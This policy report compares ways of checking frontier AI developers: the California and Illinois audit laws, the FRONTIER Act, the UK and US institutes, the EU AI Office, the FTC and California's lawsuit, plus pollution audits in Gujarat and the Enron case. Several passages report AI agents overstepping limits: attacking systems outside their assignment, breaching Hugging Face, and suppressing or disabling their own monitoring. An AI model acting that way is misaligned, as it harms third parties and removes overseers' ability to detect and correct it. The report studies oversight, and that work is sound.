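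Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor on the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not stop employees from making such reports or punish them for it. This protects an employee who reveals that a colleague faked a test, but not one who reveals a fault the audit found at the developer.

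The law treats licensed accountants differently. If they follow their profession's own standards, the law deems them to have met its rules on reports and independence, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. This spares them from following two overlapping sets of rules and should help large accounting firms enter the market. But the board, which has little reason to know about language models, may have to judge whether an AI audit was competent.

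The register could be expensive for small evaluators. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, reports the agency's estimate that the program would cost it $5–10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $100,000–200,000 a year. The law caps the fees at the cost of the program, so the state could charge less.

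### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

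The audit rule covers large frontier developers, meaning companies that develop frontier models and, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. CNHI, a news publisher, names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. The threshold could exempt a well-funded laboratory that has trained a dangerous model but earned little revenue so far.

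From January 1, 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The law firm Clark Hill explains that the auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the law and examines its internal controls. The auditor must have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the auditor can see unredacted material, but the company may impose security protocols.

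The same law requires a developer to write and implement a framework for catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally, like the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach. But the auditor checks the developer against a framework that the developer wrote itself.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also submit both to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Readers will not see what the developer redacts, but they will at least know that an audit took place, who may have been careless, and roughly what the auditor concluded. California does not guarantee anyone this information.

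Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). A company just above the revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The fine by itself is unlikely to deter a large developer, though a public lawsuit by the attorney general might worry its customers and investors. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under the law. Latham & Watkins report that only the attorney general can enforce it, while McDermott, writing before the governor signed it, also listed the emergency management agency as an enforcer.

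### Following one finding through both states

In a hypothetical case, a developer promises in its published framework to monitor all its AI agents, including those it uses only for research. In spring 2029, an auditor discovers that monitoring of one internal model has been off for five months, though nobody knows of any harm.

In California, the auditor discovers this only if the developer has chosen to hire it. The auditor gives the developer a report that describes the fault and suggests a repair. The developer may fix the monitoring at once, and many would, but neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires it to do so or requires anyone to inform the state. If the auditor is an IVO, its annual report will describe its methods but not this finding. The developer may well have broken California's frontier law by ignoring its own framework, but the attorney general cannot act without first learning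 of it. The report might come to light years later, if the model injures someone and the victim's lawyers demand it.

Illinois makes the audit mandatory. The developer still sees the report first, but within 30 days the attorney general, the emergency management agency and the public receive at least the redacted version. The attorney general can then seek a penalty. The developer might try to redact the finding by arguing that details of its monitoring would help an attacker, and the summary could be vague enough to make five months without monitoring sound like a minor lapse.

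Neither state lets the auditor order the developer to switch the monitoring back on. If the missing monitoring had let a model escape the developer's control, Illinois might separately require the developer to report the incident. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes deadlines of 72 hours for reporting critical safety incidents and 24 hours for the most urgent ones. A gap in monitoring that has caused no known harm may not count as an incident.

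### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give verifiers more power than either state does. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four colleagues. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on July 23, and Congress was still considering it in late October.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two levels of checking. A large frontier developer, one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and had revenue of more than $50 million, would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. A very large one, which has spent at least $10 billion and had revenue of more than $5 billion over the same period, would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce.

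This IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the developer followed them. The bill defines adequacy as reducing catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Weighing that risk against benefits such as faster medical research would require a lot of judgment, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree about the same model.

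Under the bill, the developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information the IVO reasonably needed. A developer that refused a licensed IVO reasonable access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect secrets, and the IVO would have to describe any important limits in its report. By contrast, Apollo had to negotiate for access to employees and training data at OpenAI.

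The missing monitoring from the example above would then lead to the following steps:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time. It must report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information invalidates an earlier favorable finding.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will correct the problem.
3. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
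4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the IVO's opinion to the department and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the IVO believes the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The first step matters most, because the developer could not soften the report before the government saw it. Officials could also challenge a redaction that seemed too broad. The procedure is weaker if the fault is serious but not an emergency. A developer that replied on time with an inadequate plan would look bad, but it might not have broken the law unless the department's regulations required the repair.

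The bill also gives IVOs a reason to report faults. An IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the developer would still choose which licensed IVO to hire, and victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. An IVO that had merely been careless could therefore lose its license but would not owe victims damages. The immunity would not extend to the developer.

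### Support and opposition

Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue mainly that they can adapt faster than legislation. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which also backs the FRONTIER Act, says the technology moves faster than any law. He wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers" that the government can hold accountable. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill doesn't write technical standards into law. An IVO could change its tests in a week, while Congress might take years.

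One alternative is to give a government institute more money to do the testing. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, objects that the necessary tests do not exist yet, and that small organizations such as METR, Apollo and Transluce do the strongest independent work with whatever access they can negotiate. This is a good argument for giving these organizations a right of access, but a weaker one for competition between them, since developers could then look for the most lenient verifier. To guard against this, the department would license verifiers under the bill and would have to revoke the license of any whose approvals proved unsound. The threat of revocation will deter lenient approvals only if the department can recognize a bad approval before a disaster reveals it.

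Companies have their own reasons to accept these laws. According to AI Central, OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California, and a developer risks little under two laws that let it avoid an audit. CNHI reported that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois legislators to create a "de facto" national standard by copying other states. A developer that already has to comply with California's and New York's laws gains from a third law that closely resembles them, even if it also has to pay for an audit. MLex (2026) reported in September that major AI companies were pressing Congress for national rules.

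Such federal rules might replace the state laws. When Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft in June, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described objections to federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Representative Chip Roy called it a "non-starter". A single national audit would spare developers from paying several auditors to ask similar questions. SB 813 is already meant to reduce this duplication by requiring the agency to accept equivalent reports where practicable. But if Congress replaced the Illinois law's audit with a weaker one, the public could lose the first compulsory audits of frontier developers before they begin in 2028.

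## Public oversight: the UK and US testing institutes, the EU AI Office and law enforcement

Private verifiers see only what a law or contract obliges a developer to show them. Governments can also check developers directly, although their powers vary. Institutes in the UK and the United States test AI models with the developers' agreement, while the European Union's AI Office can demand documents and access to models. The US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can compel evidence from a company they suspect of breaking the law, usually after something has gone wrong.

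| Authority | Can it demand evidence? | What can it do about a fault? | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Warn the developer, other agencies and the public | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff |
| CAISI, United States | No | Warn the developer and other agencies | $10 million a year; under a third of the UK institute's staff |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Require changes, take a model off the EU market, fine the developer | About 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety |
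| FTC | Yes, in an investigation | Sue, or settle for an order on future conduct | Over 1,000 staff, who cover most of the US economy |
| California attorney general | Yes, in an investigation or lawsuit | Ask a court for orders and penalties | The state's general law office |

In September 2026, more than 20 countries issued a declaration supporting binding oversight of AI. The declaration gives no one new powers, and the UK and US testing institutes have no binding powers.

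### Testing by agreement in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, is part of the government's science and technology department. Developers let it test their models, often before release, and it tells them what it finds. No law requires them to cooperate or to fix any problems.

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI testing with the work of the American road safety agency, which crashes cars, publishes the results and sets standards. That agency can buy cars from a dealer, and an AI institute can similarly buy access to a public chatbot, but only the developer can provide a version without safeguards or an unreleased model.

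Developers have reasons to cooperate anyway, because the institute has expertise that few private assessors can offer. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerously accurate, for example, an assessor may have to compare it with classified information. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025 the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, as interim director.

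In a July 2026 test that relied on this access, the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning things the model had no authority to do, in 122 runs. If each happened in a different run, the model overstepped in about 16% of runs, and with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%. That is enough to show a common problem, but 122 runs are too few to rule out a rare one.

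In September, the institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off. On simulated networks, the model sometimes attacked systems outside its assignment without being asked, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own published test, Astra had behaved better than Sol. The two tests used different tasks and conditions, so both results may be right. But a reader who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have had too favorable an impression of Astra.

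Such tests also take more work than marking answers. Testers have to check every step to find an unsanctioned action, because an agent that books the right flight passes a test of the final result even if it made a serious mistake on the way. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

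The institute publishes some of its results, and developers report others in their system cards. The detailed terms of its agreements are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how much influence a developer has over the wording or timing of its reports. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, before the institute published its report. The institute may have warned OpenAI privately before then, but customers had to decide whether to use the model before they could read the findings.

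### CAISI's money, directors and silence

The American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. The Trump administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Transformer, it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI.

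CAISI has little money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. On Brundage and colleagues' estimate, that would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits a year, with nothing left for research. The British institute's budget is about eight times as large according to Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer.

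A House bill would raise the figure to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what it required. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at a July hearing that CAISI could use more resources. He said people who can test these models could easily earn more at a private company, and he hoped to attract some of them for temporary "tours of duty".

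CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. The reason was his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In November, CAISI still had no permanent director.

CAISI had also stopped publishing its assessments by then. In June, administration officials, including the national cyber director, had told it to stop while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear politics could alter or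 mute the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and has not released it. A developer's customers therefore can't know what a model had to do to pass. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a bank could help a criminal do the same, but this does not explain why the administration has kept its testing rules private.

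Critics said the American reviews of Mythos and Sol lacked depth and consistency. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a peripheral part when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, and when it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's model just days before the company took it offline. The developers' cards for these models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from CAISI.

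CAISI may have reported its findings only to other agencies, so the missing credits do not prove that it found nothing. But the episode shows a weakness in the American arrangement, because the government used its power to restrict a model and the people who made that decision were not the people who had tested it. A developer in that position cannot easily predict what will satisfy the government, and the public cannot tell whether a restriction rests on a technical finding or a political quarrel.

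The center's purpose has also become less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies also test themselves and hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a government tester can compare developers who would never show their models to each other, though for now CAISI cannot publish the comparison.

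### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. In the meantime, the European Commission, which the office is part of, held technical discussions with developers. The limits of that approach became clear when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without obtaining access, while the British institute had already tested the model. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

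Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The office can now take the following steps with a developer of general-purpose models:

1. It asks for documents and information and sets a deadline.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The developer has to provide access, which can include source code.
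3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
4. It can fine the developer for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for developers with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the $3 million maximum in Illinois.

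The power to take a model off the market may matter more than fines. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicted that corrective orders would outnumber large fines in the first year. He also predicted that an order to stop using a system until someone proves it complies could hurt more than a single penalty.

The office has also opened an anonymous inbox for people who work with AI developers, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. An OpenAI engineer who feared being dismissed for talking to METR could use it, but a report about a project known to five people might still identify its author. A separate tool for general complaints is not anonymous and does not cover the duties of model developers.

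### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but most of the detail on who should do the testing is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

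The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. These risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The evaluators need suitable access, information, computing power and time. The Code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most tests, but evaluators often get less now. The developer includes any available reports from the evaluators in a document for the AI Office, so the regulator can see findings that the public may not.

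A developer can skip the outside test only if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable, because repeating every test after a small update would waste scarce experts' time, and a developer shouldn't have to wait indefinitely when no evaluator is available. But the developer first decides whether each exception applies, and the shortage of experts makes the second quite likely to apply. The developer also still chooses the evaluator. For Anthropic's CB-2 claim, the Code would support a demand for an outside biological test of Mythos 5.1, and the AI Office could ask to see the result, but Anthropic could pick the testers.

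Under the Code, signatories must also report serious incidents. They must submit their first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The report goes to the authorities, not to victims, who would also find it useful.

### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients.

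Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". A company that receives a simple request about an AI system, such as a finished product, is free to ignore it and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. But the Act lets the Commission fine a model developer for failing to comply with a request, so these requests were probably binding despite their title. The developers of the most advanced models had answered by November.

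Whether the Act covers the incidents that caused concern is less certain. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. A Commission official, however, said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

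The official's reading is appealing because a model that attacks a company's servers does the same damage whether or not anyone can buy it. The Act also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, which may help the Commission. But OpenAI intended its tests to be isolated, and a developer could argue that an accident does not put a model on the market. If a court agreed, Europe's strongest powers would cover the models companies sell but not the more dangerous ones they might keep for themselves.

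On November 6, the EU AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Several outlets had called the inquiry an investigation in October, but in November the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, still described formal investigations as a possible later step.

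In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report cannot fix that, because a developer can't report an attack it has not noticed.

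### Forty people

Before its new powers took effect, the AI Office had about 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Those 40 are less than half the number of technical staff at the British institute, and their work also includes legal enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy nonprofit Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

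The EU AI Office has brought in some outside expertise. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission announced the appointment of Professor Abate, who works on verifying and controlling AI systems and will support the office's evaluation of models. The office's scientific panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. These advisers can help the office ask better questions, but reading a thousand transcripts of the kind METR examined would still take a large team or a great deal of computing power.

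In an open letter summarized by Uuk, Pour Demain and two other organizations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims itself, including how much computing power a developer has used and how its models scored on tests. Until then, the office may be able to compel answers from developers but unable to check whether they are correct.

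### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, and confirmed the investigation in September. Two weeks later, it sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cited an Axios report that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

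These demands can give the FTC much more access than an embedded assessor has. OpenAI has not promised Apollo access to its internal messages, and Apollo can speak freely only to approved staff. The FTC can ask for those messages and question employees under oath. If OpenAI refused, the agency could ask a court to enforce the demand.

NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reported that the FTC was also expected to examine METR, and that the agency planned to send demands to other organizations later. METR has unpublished material, including the private version of the Hugging Face report. Confidentiality agreements do not normally protect a document from a government demand, so officials could compare the private version with the public one to check whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

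A demand to METR could also make voluntary assessment harder. A developer's lawyers would have to assume that anything METR saw might reach an agency that could sue, and might advise the company to show METR less. METR is also small, so answering a broad demand could keep some of its staff from testing models. The FTC could avoid much of this by asking the developers first and requesting from METR only what they could not supply.

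What the FTC learns in an investigation may stay private for a long time. The agency generally has to keep the material confidential while it investigates, and it may close the case without publishing a report. The public usually learns the details only if the agency sues or settles.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law, which covers misleading statements to the public, and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported Bonta's argument that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

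California's complaint says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. OpenAI must have known about these incidents to count them, so the public record was incomplete because the company had not reported them all by then, not because it had failed to discover them.

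IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, so the count may mix serious intrusions with smaller lapses. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, but the company may have given the figure in response or volunteered it. Even a voluntary answer was probably easier to obtain because OpenAI knew the state could compel one.

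Much of the rest of the complaint was already public. The state cites OpenAI's own disclosures and the figure of about 700 agents, which Wijk and colleagues had published in August. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that OpenAI said in early October it had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is a particular problem for any assessor, because even a court cannot obtain logs that an agent prevented the company from making.

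OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The state accuses it of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on any of these claims. OpenAI's point about other developers has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models broke into places they should not have. But that would not excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI, and a state can reasonably begin with the company behind the largest known attack.

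California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 between them. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who saw one. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the same law and a related one, by counting individual pieces of misleading marketing. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates.

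Such an order would go further than anything METR, Apollo or an IVO under California's law can impose. A trial could also put internal messages, sworn testimony and the instructions OpenAI gave its agents on the public record. But judges often seal trade secrets, and many cases settle before trial, so the case might end with new promises from OpenAI and little of the evidence made public.

### What public authority adds

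In principle, public oversight has three advantages. It can be compulsory, officials owe a duty to the public, and the developer does not pay them as a client. The record in 2026 most clearly supports the advantage of compulsion. OpenAI gave California a number it had not given its customers, and the AI Office obtained answers from companies that had previously chosen what to tell it.

A duty to the public is worth less if officials cannot act on it. Because the White House stopped CAISI from publishing, even good tests by CAISI give the public no reason to change its mind about a developer's claims. The government might still use the findings to make a developer fix a problem, but the episodes in June suggest that it does not always consult the people who did the testing.

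A government that collects no fees from AI companies can still have a financial interest in them. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, but a government that depends on an industry's taxes might hesitate to do anything that could drive a company away. Elected officials may also have a reason to sue, since suing an unpopular company can win votes.

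Speed is the strongest argument for private assessors. METR and Redwood Research published their findings 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. California filed its lawsuit after 126 days, and the AI Office was still asking how many incidents had occurred. Some of that difference is justified, because a company facing a large penalty deserves time to answer. METR was also quick only because OpenAI invited it in and supplied the computing credits, whereas an investigator with legal powers would not need an invitation.

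The European rules let the AI Office combine its right of access with outside expertise by appointing experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. An expert from METR or a university could then use that right of access and would report to the office instead of the developer. But to find independent experts, the office would have to compete with developers, private assessors and other governments hiring from the same small pool.

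## Private audits tried in other fields: Indian factories, public companies, Boeing and New York hiring software

Most arrangements for checking AI developers are too new to have a track record. Private audits in other fields have run for years, and researchers and official investigators have studied how some of them performed.

### Gujarat: who should pay the auditor?

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

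The scheme had good safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

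The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They chose 233 plants at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules ran for two years, 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool, funded by the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
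3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

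Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with independent measurements under both systems.

Under the old rules, many auditors had been making numbers up. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but when the colleges repeated the readings, only 41% were. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good, but the colleges found only 19% there.

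Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings at these plants met the standard, compared with about 84% of the auditors' readings. The new rules cut that 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. If auditors erred only in the plants' favor, they passed about 65% of illegal readings under the old rules and about 14% under the new ones. In the discovery-and-reporting formula, *dr* therefore rose from about 35% to about 86%.

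About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The drop was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Enforcement patterns probably explain this, because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was below 1.5 times the limit.

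The pollution result is less certain than the result on false reports. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the most extreme readings cuts the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment, central payment and repeat checks each contributed, because all three began together at the same plants. The sample was too small to test each one separately. Some might also have failed alone, since a plant that could still pick its auditor would have looked for a lenient one even if the auditor was paid centrally.

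The bonuses started a year after the other changes, so there is some separate evidence of their effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses began, with no similar jump at the other plants. However, nobody randomized the timing, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed.

The design rules out that the new rules simply attracted better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied. Higher pay alone is also an unlikely explanation, since the extra income would have helped auditors' work at both groups of plants.

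Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

This is strong evidence that AI developers should not choose or directly pay their auditors, who could perhaps be funded by an industry levy instead. The repeat checks are harder to copy. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same instrument should get similar numbers, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model could replace a weapons expert, so a bonus for matching a second evaluator might reward following the consensus. Repeat checks would suit narrower questions, such as whether a second team gets the same score when it runs the same tests on a stored copy of the model.

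AI also has far fewer auditors and companies to audit. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and hundreds of similar plants, so the cluster of readings just under the limit was easy to see. Five or six AI developers are too few to show such a pattern. With only a few capable evaluators, random assignment would have few to choose from, and each new evaluator would need time to learn a developer's systems. For complex fields, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

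They also suggest that an auditor in a concentrated market may have a stronger reason to protect its reputation. But they add that, judging by recent American history, even very concentrated audit markets need a regulator.

### Enron and the PCAOB: who checks the auditor?

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

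Andersen's failure was at least partly one of reporting, because some people at the firm had seen the danger. Carl Bass, a partner who advised colleagues on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters after the client complained. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. A record of the meeting mentions that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year.

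The Enron case also counts against DeAngelo's argument that large auditors have too much to lose to protect a single client. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below the 10–15% that usually causes concern, but it was very important to the Houston office and to the partner in charge of the audit. Andersen would not have breached a limit on the share of a firm's income from one client.

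At the time, large accounting firms peer-reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a clean report, which Andersen announced about a month after Enron's bankruptcy. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. WorldCom, another Andersen client, had admitted to an even larger accounting fraud in June 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a few weeks later.

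The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and can fine or ban auditors. Public companies and brokerages fund it, so it does not rely on the audit firms for money. The act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

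Congress still let companies choose and pay their own auditors. It did not require them to change auditors periodically, though three former SEC chairmen had argued for this.

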